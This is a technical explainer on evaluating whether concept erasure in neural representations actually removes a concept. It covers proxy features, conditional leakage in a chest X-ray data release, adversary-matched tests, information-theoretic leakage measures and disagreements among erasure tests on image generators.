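An evaluator could group a language model's vectors into clusters and release only the cluster numbers. The certificate would not cover the original vectors, because vectors in the same cluster can still differ. Clusters formed without regard to the concept may also reveal it. Jovanović and colleagues tried clustering as an encoder and concluded that methods that ignore fairness are likely to give unfavourable results.

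## Leftover signal carried by correlated features

A concept can stay predictable after erasure because the vector still contains a feature correlated with it, called a *proxy feature*. For example, occupation can help a probe predict gender, and a diagnosis can help it predict a treatment. A probe's score alone does not show whether it detected the concept or a proxy.

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, and that 80% of the surgeons are men and 80% of the nurses are women. One probe detects only occupation, while another detects a trace of gender itself and predicts gender correctly for 80% of the people in each occupation.

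| | Everyone | Male surgeons, female nurses | Female surgeons, male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that detects occupation | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Probe that detects gender | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Scoring the exceptions separately distinguishes these two probes, but a probe can score 0% on the exceptions even when the vectors still contain information about gender. If the vectors encode occupation and also a weak signal that predicts gender correctly 60% of the time, the most accurate rule still predicts gender from occupation alone. That rule does not use the weak signal and gets every exception wrong.

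### Why probes rely on proxies

A probe can use a proxy even when doing so does not improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for a case that should favour a probe that ignores the proxy. Some coordinates encode only the concept and others only the task, and a linear probe can classify every example correctly from the concept coordinates alone. The probe has the largest possible *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Unpenalised logistic regression approaches this solution if it trains for long enough on such data. The probe still gives weight to the task coordinates if these also separate the examples nearest the boundary.

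Suppose one coordinate encodes gender and another encodes occupation. For the people nearest the boundary, the values are (+1, +0.5) for men and (−1, −0.5) for women. For everyone else, the gender coordinate is +3 or −3, and the occupation coordinate is +0.5 for surgeons and −0.5 for nurses of either gender. A probe that uses only the gender coordinate classifies everyone correctly with a margin of 1. Giving occupation half as much weight as gender keeps every classification correct and raises the margin to √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12.

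An eraser that removes the direction its probe uses will then damage the task information. In this example, removing the slanted direction changes the occupation coordinate from +0.5 to −0.8 for a male surgeon with a gender value of +3, and from +0.5 to +1.6 for a female surgeon with a gender value of −3. An occupation classifier that gave both the same label before the edit would now label the man a nurse.

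Kumar and colleagues tested this on INLP, which repeatedly removes the directions a linear probe uses. They trained task classifiers on examples that all had the same concept value, so the concept didn't help predict the task label and INLP should not have lowered the classifiers' accuracy. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Two other tasks used Elazar and Goldberg's tweets. Kumar and colleagues varied κ, the share of examples on which the task and concept labels agree. At every κ above 50%, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to chance accuracy and the tweet classifiers to below 60%.

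In another experiment, they trained linear probes to detect negation words in the vectors of a contradiction classifier that did not use those words. When κ was 50%, the probes were about 50% accurate, no better than chance. Their accuracy rose with κ, although the vectors still contained no separate signal for negation. An evaluator whose test set correlated negation with contradiction would therefore have reported leakage of a feature that was absent.

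Probe accuracy can also suggest that a concept has been erased when it has not. After adversarial training on the contradiction task, probe accuracy stopped falling at about κ, which is the accuracy expected after successful erasure because the task features alone predict the concept that well. But Kumar and colleagues proved that a representation that still contains the concept can give exactly the same probe accuracy as one that does not. They therefore took the examples where the task and concept labels disagree and compared the task classifier's accuracy on them with that of a classifier trained without the correlation. After adversarial training, the task classifier was still well below the comparison classifier on the contradiction task, and on the tweets the gap was about as large as after ordinary training.

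That comparison shows whether a task classifier *uses* the concept, not whether the vectors reveal it. The proof also assumes that task and concept occupy separate coordinates, and the experiments cover only INLP and one adversarial method. LEACE does not use a probe, but it removes whatever covaries with the concept, including the part that comes from proxies.

### What the task label reveals and what the vectors add

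In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He and colleagues separate two sources of leakage. They consider a hospital that shares vectors of chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung. The task label W is 1 if the lung has collapsed. The concept Z is 1 if the image shows a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. The 19,237 images divide as follows:

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
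|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No collapsed lung | 170 | 15,871 |

Anyone who knows the diagnosis can guess who has a tube without seeing a vector. He and colleagues call this *imputation*. *Conditional leakage* is what the vectors reveal about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The amount of imputation depends on the association between the two labels,

β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0).

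Here 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so β is 0.77.

To find the AUROC of the diagnosis alone, draw one random image with a tube and one without. Write π₁ and π₀ for the two probabilities in β. The diagnosis ranks the pair correctly with probability π₁(1 − π₀), wrongly with probability (1 − π₁)π₀, and otherwise ties, which counts as half. This gives an AUROC of 1/2 + β/2. If β is negative, the guesser can reverse the ranking, so the most that the label can reveal is

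1/2 + |β|/2,

or 0.886 for the X-rays.

This ceiling also applies to any probe on vectors that add nothing about the concept beyond the task label. Such a probe's AUROC for the tube is 1/2 + β(A − 1/2), where A is the probability that it scores a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one, and A cannot exceed 1. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore shows conditional leakage, but a lower one does not rule it out, because erasure may have made the probe worse at comparing patients with different diagnoses.

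The *conditional AUROC* uses only comparisons within a diagnosis. It is a weighted average of the AUROC in each task group,

Σ v_w AUROC(Z | W = w), with v_w = n_w1 n_w0 / Σ_u n_u1 n_u0,

where n_w1 and n_w0 are the numbers of test examples in group w with and without the concept. Each group's weight is its share of the possible pairs. On the X-rays, the 170 images with a tube but no collapsed lung take part in just over half of them, so the result depends heavily on a few patients.

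### The chest X-ray audit

He and colleagues applied LEACE to vectors from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. They also tested the variant described earlier that equalises the class means within each diagnosis. The first two rows come from the better of logistic regression and a neural network, chosen on separate data. In the second and third rows, the probe also received the diagnosis. All the scores are AUROCs on new patients:

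| | Unedited | LEACE | Within-diagnosis LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vectors alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the ordinary probe scored 0.804 at predicting who had a tube, below the ceiling of 0.886 from using the diagnosis alone. An audit that compared only these two scores would have passed the vectors. Within diagnosis groups, however, the probe scored 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), above the 0.578 that chance could explain under a permutation test.

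The ordinary score didn't show this because about 80% of its comparisons are between patients with different diagnoses. How well the patients are ranked within a diagnosis affects only the other 20%.

The 0.804 also understates what an attacker could infer from the erased vectors alone. A neural network trained to detect collapsed lungs from the same vectors scored 0.880 when used to predict tube status, because collapsed lungs and tubes are correlated. The network had about four times as many training images as the tube probe, which probably explains much of the difference.

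The hospital would also have picked the wrong eraser if it had relied on the ordinary score. The within-diagnosis variant scores 0.857 and LEACE scores 0.804, which makes the variant look leakier, although the two leak almost equally within diagnoses. The difference is mostly diagnosis information that the hospital meant to share, and the variant preserves far more of it for a linear probe.

A third eraser increased conditional leakage, raising a neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. It subtracts the overall difference between the class means from the vectors of patients with tubes. Most of that difference reflects the diagnosis, so the subtraction separates patients with tubes from others who have the same diagnosis.

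The evidence from a realistic release rests on this one pair of labels, and He and colleagues had already explored the same images before fixing their hypotheses. They also found conditional leakage with two other image models. On the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly associated, the conditional AUROC after LEACE averaged 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the image model. The ordinary AUROC averaged only about 0.003 higher. Separating the two kinds of leakage therefore matters most when the task and concept are strongly associated.

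### A representation that is independent of the concept

Even complete independence from the concept does not rule out conditional leakage. He and colleagues give an example with two fair bits, a task label W and a concept Z, that are independent of each other. The erased representation X is their exclusive-or, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ:

| W | Z | X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
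| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the examples with X = 1 have the concept, and so do half of those with X = 0. The mutual information between X and Z is therefore zero, and no probe given only X can beat chance. But X and W together determine Z. When W = 0, Z equals X, and when W = 1, Z is the opposite of X, so the conditional leakage is one bit.

This example also shows why a within-group probe should be fitted separately in each group. A single score based on X has an AUROC of 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, which averages 0.5. A linear probe given both X and W does no better, because no weighted sum of two bits gives their exclusive-or. A separate probe trained in each group finds the concept. He and colleagues used one model for both groups, so their logistic regression could miss a signal whose direction differs between diagnoses, although their neural network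 could learn it.

Here X is also independent of the task label W, so it is useless for the task. The leak harms only people whose task label the adversary learns from another source. If a representation fully determined W, the adversary would learn nothing new from W, so independence from Z would also rule out conditional leakage.

### Why global and within-group guardedness conflict

When the task and concept are associated, a linear eraser cannot guard the concept both overall and within each task group without destroying the linear task signal. Take any linear score s of the erased vectors, and suppose that the concept is linearly guarded within each group. The average of s then depends only on the task label. Call it g₀ when W is 0 and g₁ when W is 1. Averaging over the task labels of people with concept value z gives

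E(s | Z = z) = g₀ + P(W = 1 | Z = z)(g₁ − g₀).

Subtracting the value for z = 0 from the value for z = 1 leaves

E(s | Z = 1) − E(s | Z = 0) = β(g₁ − g₀).

Guarding the concept overall requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀ for every linear score, so the task label is linearly guarded too. He and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for complete independence. If the erased vectors are independent of a concept associated with the task but still contain information about the task, they must also contain information about the concept within at least one task group.

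Suppose a diagnosis score for the X-rays averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for patients without one, regardless of whether they have a tube. Patients with tubes average 0.88 and patients without tubes average 0.11. To make the averages of these two groups equal while keeping a gap of 1 between the diagnoses, an eraser has to lower the scores of patients with tubes by 0.77 relative to patients with the same diagnosis but no tube. Patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube then average only 0.23 more than patients with neither.

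Before LEACE, a linear diagnosis probe separated patients with a collapsed lung and a tube from patients with neither at an AUROC of 0.949. LEACE reduced this to 0.614, compared with 0.808 after LEACE for patients with a collapsed lung and no tube.

Sampling error cannot explain all the leakage within diagnoses. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same images they released, logistic regression given the diagnosis still detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. The within-diagnosis variant brought both AUROCs close to 0.5.

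The conflict also affects comparisons between erasers at the same overall leakage. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, LEACE lowered worst-group accuracy from 56.5% to 13.7% on bird photographs whose backgrounds correlate with bird type. Separating task and concept before applying LEACE raised that accuracy to 74.5%, with linear leakage still low. But if overall linear leakage is exactly zero, keeping a larger difference between the task groups' means requires a larger concept difference within the groups. Reports of such utility gains therefore need to include leakage scores within each task group.

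### Ways to separate the concept from its proxies

*Balanced test sets* contain equal numbers of every combination of task and concept, so β is zero and the task label alone doesn't help predict the concept. The probe's training data need balancing too, or the probe will learn the proxy and may ignore the concept. Balancing can mean discarding most of the data. The X-rays include only 170 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, so a fully balanced set would have 680 of the original 19,237. Balancing can also reveal differences that an ordinary test misses. In the X-ray example, LEACE makes the average diagnosis scores of patients with and without tubes equal for the hospital's mix of patients, but in a balanced sample the patients with tubes would average 0.77 lower. The exclusive-or example still passes a balanced test because its four combinations are already equally common.

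*Probes within task groups* detect the exclusive-or and are the most direct test when there is one task label with a few values. Kumar and colleagues similarly train a clean reference probe only on examples that share a task label. The main difficulty is that the groups can be small. He and colleagues had one to nine validation images per fold with a tube but no collapsed lung, so they had to choose between probes by ordinary AUROC. With the two other image models, this selection gave conditional AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648, although the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

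Comparing patients within a labelled group also controls only for the proxy that the label names. Doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse than a small one, so the size of the collapse may help predict a tube even among patients with the same diagnosis. The 0.771 could therefore partly reflect severity, which is information a hospital might be happy to share.

*Conditional usable information*, introduced earlier, can control for several proxies at once, including continuous ones such as the size of the collapse, without dividing the patients into ever smaller groups. But the predictors must be able to capture interactions between the vector and the proxies. With linear predictors, the measure would be 0 bits in the exclusive-or example, where the true value is 1 bit.

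*Counterfactual pairs* are two versions of an input that differ only in the concept, such as a biography with its pronouns swapped. Every proxy is then equally common in both classes, including proxies that nobody thought to list. Kumar and colleagues built artificial sentences that could be paired this way, using sentence length as the concept, and measured how much a classifier's predicted probability changed when they altered the length. To test erasure, one can train a probe to tell the two versions apart.

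Comparing an example with its edited copy can test only what the edit changes. Swapping pronouns, for example, leaves "husband" in place, and some edits are hard to make, such as adding a realistic chest tube to an X-ray. These pairs also hold proxies such as occupation constant, so they can't measure how well someone could guess gender from occupation.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, remove the correlation by recombining parts of the vectors. They split each vector into a concept part and a remainder, then combine the concept part of one text with the remainder of another, so that the two parts are independent. They then measure how much the remainder reveals about the concept in the language model's next word. This method needs no edited texts or separate probe, but many of the combined vectors would never occur in practice. It is better suited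 to studying how a model uses a concept than what an outsider could infer.

### When proxy signal counts as leakage

Researchers disagree about whether erasure should remove proxy signal. Definitions that require zero mutual information, like the one Simai and colleagues use, count all of it as surviving concept information. Such definitions suit erasers meant to keep a concept secret, because an adversary could infer gender from occupation even if gender were not encoded directly.

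Guerner and colleagues reject that requirement for studying models. In their example, a language model uses "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time, and never uses "go" or "walks". Knowing which verb the model will use is then enough to tell whether it is singular or plural, which amounts to 0.88 bits of information about number. Reducing that information to zero would require erasing the verb's identity too. They argue that an eraser succeeds if it removes the part of the vector that encodes number, even if number can still be inferred from the verb. Kumar and colleagues take a similar view, and count damage to correlated task features as a failure of the eraser.

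He and colleagues take a third position, which applies to data shared for an agreed purpose. They count only what the vectors reveal beyond the task label, because a useful release has to disclose what the label reveals. They cite earlier privacy research in support, including work on differential privacy, which permits inferences about a person that follow from statistics about the whole population.

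Their argument is convincing if the recipients are entitled to know the diagnosis. If they are not, the diagnosis is also a leak, and subtracting what it reveals about tubes would make the release look safer than it is. Even when the recipients are entitled to the diagnosis, a patient may object to anyone inferring the treatment by any means. Reporting the ceiling with the ordinary and conditional AUROCs lets readers with either view judge the release.

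## Choosing the evaluation to fit the adversary

Whether an eraser has removed a concept depends on who might try to recover it. As He and colleagues found on the celebrity photographs, LEACE can bring linear probes close to chance while neural networks still detect the concept easily. Adversaries also differ in what they can see, what they already know about each person, and how many labelled examples and how much computing power they have. An evaluator has to settle these points before choosing a probe.

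### A fixed linear classifier on top

Suppose a company erases gender from the vectors of job applications and passes them to a linear classifier that it has already trained. Outsiders see only the decisions. The classifier's weights will not change, so the evaluator does not need to search for the best probe and can simply count the decisions for new applicants. If the classifier shortlists 30% of women and 34% of men, the best guess is "man" for everyone on the shortlist and "woman" for everyone else. Its balanced accuracy is

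(34% + 70%) / 2 = 52%.

With 5,000 women and 5,000 men, the standard error is about half a percentage point. A neural network might predict gender from the vectors with 90% accuracy, but outsiders who never see the vectors could not use it.

Counting also works for classifiers with many labels. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that the output of such classifiers can reveal a linearly erased concept. For these classifiers, the evaluator should choose the best guess of the concept for each label on one half of the data and score the guesses on the other half, because luck would otherwise inflate the result.

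If outsiders see the classifier's score as well as its decision, the evaluator should also test whether the spread of scores differs between the two groups. If the company may retrain the classifier, the evaluator should use a well-optimised linear probe, because the test should cover every linear classifier the company could end up with.

### Later layers of the same network

Researchers often erase a concept at one layer to see how the rest of the network behaves without it. In that case, the later layers are the adversary. They are nonlinear, but their weights are fixed, so they cannot adapt to the edit. A neural-network probe on the edited layer may therefore find information that the later layers cannot use, and a linear probe may miss information that they will make linearly readable again.

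A better test is to run the rest of the network on the edited vectors and train a probe at each later layer. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this after linearly removing part-of-speech information from a language model's vectors. When the model could see the word and the edit came in one of the first seven layers, probes at later layers scored only 5.7 to 12.7 points below normal. When the word was hidden and the edit came at the second layer, later probes were 32.7% to 42.1% accurate. Probably the identity of a visible word survives the linear edit, and later layers can recover its part of speech from that.

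A successful probe at a later layer shows that the information is present there, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the evaluator can compare the change in the network's output after the erasure with the change after an equally large edit in a random direction.

### A recipient of released vectors

In the X-ray example, He and colleagues consider a hospital that takes part in the data sharing. It has records of which of its patients had a chest tube and wants to infer the same about other hospitals' patients. Because it can train any classifier on the erased vectors, the evaluator should use several probe families and test them on patients whose labels the attacker lacks. He and colleagues also give one attacker the true diagnosis, even if the release would not include it, so that the test does not understate leakage under any release plan.

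Whether a probe detects the concept can depend on how many labels it is trained on. In the earlier example with 768 coordinates and class means half a standard deviation apart, a simple linear probe would be right 50.9% of the time with 100 labels and 59.3% with 100,000. The evaluator should therefore report leakage at several training set sizes, up to the largest an adversary could plausibly obtain. That can be larger than the number of labels available for the released patients, because if the image model and the eraser are both public, anyone can run their own labelled X-rays through them and train on the results.

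A concept can be too rare to test. He et al. required at least 30 images with the concept and 30 without it to train the attacker, and at least 20 of each per diagnosis in each test fold. These are minimums for running the test, and a chance-level score from so few images would be weak evidence of erasure.

### Open weights and matched controls

A guarantee about fixed representations does not apply when someone can edit the model's earlier layers. For a model with open weights, it is more useful to measure how many labels and training steps it takes to recover the concept, compared with the same model without erasure.

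Sharma and Khattar made this comparison with an image network and six pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs. They retrained the network's last block and a new classifier on 4,000 labelled images, in four versions of the network. These are the average accuracies on the target classes:

| Version | Start | 10 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 49.7% | 91.5% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
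| Fixed LEACE layer | 50.2% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Random edit of one direction | 49.6% | 91.6% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Last block reset to random weights | 50.7% | 79.4% | 85.2% | 94.3% | 95.7% |

The network with the LEACE layer reached 91.7% accuracy after ten steps, but the network without erasure learned just as fast, so the layer added no measurable delay. Without this control, the result could have been mistaken for quick recovery of knowledge that LEACE had suppressed. The differences were well within the five-point equivalence margin that Sharma and Khattar had fixed in advance. Removing the concept's direction also had no more effect than removing a random one. The reset version learned more slowly, which shows that existing features in the last block helped.

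The controls do not show whether those features were specific to the target classes or useful for images in general. Testing this would require a network trained without those classes, like the retrained baseline Yong and colleagues used for unlearning. The first measurement after the start was at step ten, when most of the learning had already happened, so the experiment could have missed a shorter delay. It also used only one, fairly large label budget, so erasure might still slow down an adversary with only a few labels.

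Retraining also reduced the model's accuracy on eight other classes from about 84% to 39%. An adversary who wants only the concept may not care, but one who also needs the model's other abilities would, so the evaluator should report this loss too.

### Matching the test to the setting

| Setting | Probe class | Label budget | Data split | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear classifier | None, count its outputs | Enough to estimate the rates in each group | People new to the eraser and the classifier | Balanced accuracy of the best guess from the output |
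| Later layers of the network | Linear probes at each later layer, plus the network's own output | Enough for the probes' learning curves to level off | Separate texts for eraser, probes and test | Probe accuracy and change in output, against a random edit |
| Recipient of released vectors | Best of several families, with and without the task label | Several sizes, up to the most an adversary could obtain | Separate people, and separate hospitals if the attack crosses hospitals | AUROC overall and within task groups, precision of the most confident guesses |
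| Holder of open weights | Retraining of the model itself | Several numbers of labels and training steps | Retraining data separate from test data | Effort needed to reach a harmful accuracy, against matched controls |

### Measuring the adversary's gain

Security researchers often define leakage by how much better an adversary does after seeing a system's output. Romanelli and Palamidessi (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, describe a general version called *g-leakage*. The adversary chooses a guess w and receives a gain g(w, z) if the secret turns out to be z. The best expected gain before seeing the output is

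V₀ = max_w Σ_z p(z) g(w, z),

and after seeing an output y it is, on average,

V₁ = Σ_y max_w Σ_z p(z) p(y | z) g(w, z).

Additive leakage is V₁ − V₀, and multiplicative leakage is V₁/V₀.

Suppose 10% of patients have a chest tube, and the erased vectors reveal only a signal that is positive for 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of the others:

| | Positive signal | Negative signal |
|---|---|---|
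| Tube | 8% | 2% |
| No tube | 18% | 72% |

An adversary who gains 1 for every correct guess will always guess "no tube". This is right 90% of the time with or without the signal, so the leakage is zero. Now suppose that correctly identifying a tube is worth 9 and correctly ruling one out is worth 1. Without the signal, either guess has an expected gain of 0.9. With it, the adversary guesses "tube" after a positive signal and "no tube" after a negative one, for an expected gain of

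9 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.72 = 1.44.

The additive leakage is 0.54 and the multiplicative leakage is 1.6, although the signal is the same.

*Maximal leakage* is for cases where the evaluator does not know what the adversary wants. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, let the adversary guess any discrete fact that depends on the secret, and take the largest factor by which the output can raise the chance of guessing it. They prove that the logarithm of this factor is

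L = log₂ Σ_y max_z p(y | z).

Here L is log₂(0.8 + 0.8), or about 0.68 bits, so no such adversary can improve its performance by more than a factor of 1.6. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) shows that the limit also holds for every nonnegative gain function.

For example, suppose all the patients with a tube are in one hospital ward and the rest are spread evenly over nine others. Without the signal, an adversary guessing a patient's ward would be right 10% of the time. With the signal, the adversary can guess the tube ward after a positive signal and any other ward after a negative one, and be right 16% of the time (8% from each case). The signal doesn't improve accuracy on tubes, but it makes a guess at the ward 1.6 times as likely to be right.

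For a binary concept, the sum in the formula is twice the best possible balanced accuracy, so the FARE certificate described earlier also limits maximal leakage. Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be far larger. For example, if a signal predicts the concept correctly 51% of the time on balanced classes, the maximal leakage is about 0.03 bits and the mutual information is about 0.0003 bits.

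Estimating these quantities for erased vectors is as hard as estimating mutual information. Issa and colleagues show that more examples are needed when there are more possible outputs or when the rarest secret is rarer. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) uses nearest-neighbour rules whose error approaches that of the best adversary as the data grow, but with a finite sample their error may still be much higher. Romanelli and Palamidessi instead turn g-leakage into an ordinary classification problem by building the gains into the training data. In the tube example, this means counting each X-ray with a tube nine times. A classifier's gain on separate data is then a lower bound on the best adversary's gain, apart from sampling error.

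### When a few people are badly exposed

Even maximal leakage averages over outputs. Suppose 2% of the patients with a tube have a vector that nobody without a tube could have, and the other vectors reveal almost nothing. Maximal leakage is then only log₂ 1.02, about 0.03 bits. But anyone who sees a revealing vector can be certain that the patient has a tube, when the chance was 10% before. Issa and colleagues accept such rare exposures by design. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian and Cervia, 2022) measures the leakage from each output separately, which gives log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, for the revealing vectors.

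A probe's confidence can help the evaluator find people whose information is still exposed. Suppose the vectors of 10,000 people, half of them women, reveal gender with certainty for 100 people and not at all for the rest. The expected accuracy is 50.5%, only one standard error above chance, so a test of overall accuracy would usually miss the leakage. If the probe is most confident about those 100 people, its 100 most confident predictions will all be correct.

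*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis, 2025) reports both precision, the share of predictions that are right, and recall, the share of people the adversary makes a prediction about. In experiments on moderately anonymised tables, this approach found a risk in over 25% of attacks that an earlier measure had labelled safe.

Measuring how many people an adversary can identify at a low false-positive rate helps, but that score is also an average. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) evaluates attacks that try to tell whether an image was in a network's training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack detected about 4% of the training images overall, but it detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. Adding well-protected people to a data set improves the average without helping anyone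 who is exposed. Aerni and colleagues instead add test examples that resemble the most exposed ones and score only those. An evaluator of an eraser could likewise compute a separate score for people with unusual vectors.

Exposure can also differ between groups. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) found that attacks on a model's training data depend strongly on how closely the sensitive attribute correlates with the model's output. This is another reason to report leakage for each group as well as overall.

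### Disagreement among tests on image generators

Tests of the same edited model can disagree even when they all look for the same concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested seven erasers on an image generator, with ten objects and three art styles as the concepts. Besides ordinary prompts, they used searches over possible inputs, visual context and added noise during generation. A classifier judged how often the erased concept appeared, and how well the model still produced unrelated concepts. Some of the results were:

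| Eraser | Ordinary prompts | Input search A | Input search B | Visual context | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

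All five erasers look successful with ordinary prompts. RECE does better than Task Vector against one input search and far worse against the other. STEREO and Task Vector are almost equal against input search A, but STEREO does worse than Task Vector with visual context and better with added noise. Input search A finds the most surviving concept information overall, though adding noise sometimes brings back a concept when both searches fail.

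Lu and colleagues also tracked what the model generated as the erasure grew stronger. With some erasure methods, it generated a consistent substitute, while with others its images varied. They take this as a sign that some methods suppress the concept itself and others only steer the model away from it, though they acknowledge the pattern is not always reliable.

Some of these tests also give the model part of the answer. In one visual test, the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part the researchers had provided. It found the concept in 62% to 69% of images from the models edited with each eraser, compared with 78% for the unedited model, so this score barely distinguishes the erasure methods.

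In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed internal features associated with the erased concept and used changes to random features as a matched control. Across five erasers, bicycles reappeared in 81% to 100% of images after the targeted changes and in 0% to 44% after the random ones. Monet's style never returned. The control shows that disturbing the model is usually not enough to bring back a bicycle. But the changes carried information from the original model, so the recovery does not prove that the edited model had kept the concept. Shi and colleagues also warn that a failure to recover a concept applies only to the changes they tried.

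### Testing too weak or too strong an adversary

A weak adversary makes a poor eraser look safe. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five privacy defences and found that earlier evaluations had understated leakage by an order of magnitude, partly because their attacks were not adapted to the defences. An adapted adversary knows how the protection works. In the face-vector test, for example, restoring the order of the shuffled blocks mattered more than changing the classifier.

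Demanding too much protection can destroy useful information. In the X-ray release, LEACE hides from linear probes even what the diagnosis reveals about chest tubes, which recipients are allowed to infer. This lowered a linear diagnosis probe's AUROC by 0.176, compared with 0.042 for the variant that works within each diagnosis. Yet both methods reveal about the same amount about chest tubes beyond what the diagnosis reveals. On the image generator, the erasers that best resisted input search A also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

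A weak baseline also exaggerates the threat. Francis describes a study of a model for choosing drug doses, in which an attack seemed to improve predictions about patients by 22%. The improvement was only 3% when compared with predictions about patients outside the model's training data. An owner who relied on the larger figure could withhold the model without good reason.

Requiring a proof against every adversary can also rule out a good defence. Aerni and colleagues tested a method that adds noise during training, using so little that its formal guarantee was practically meaningless. It still protected the data better than all five other defences at similar accuracy.

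Overestimating the adversary is usually easier to correct than underestimating it. A hospital that has withheld too much can release more later, but it cannot recall vectors that others have already copied. Before an irreversible release, the evaluator should therefore allow for adversaries with more labels and computing power than any known today.
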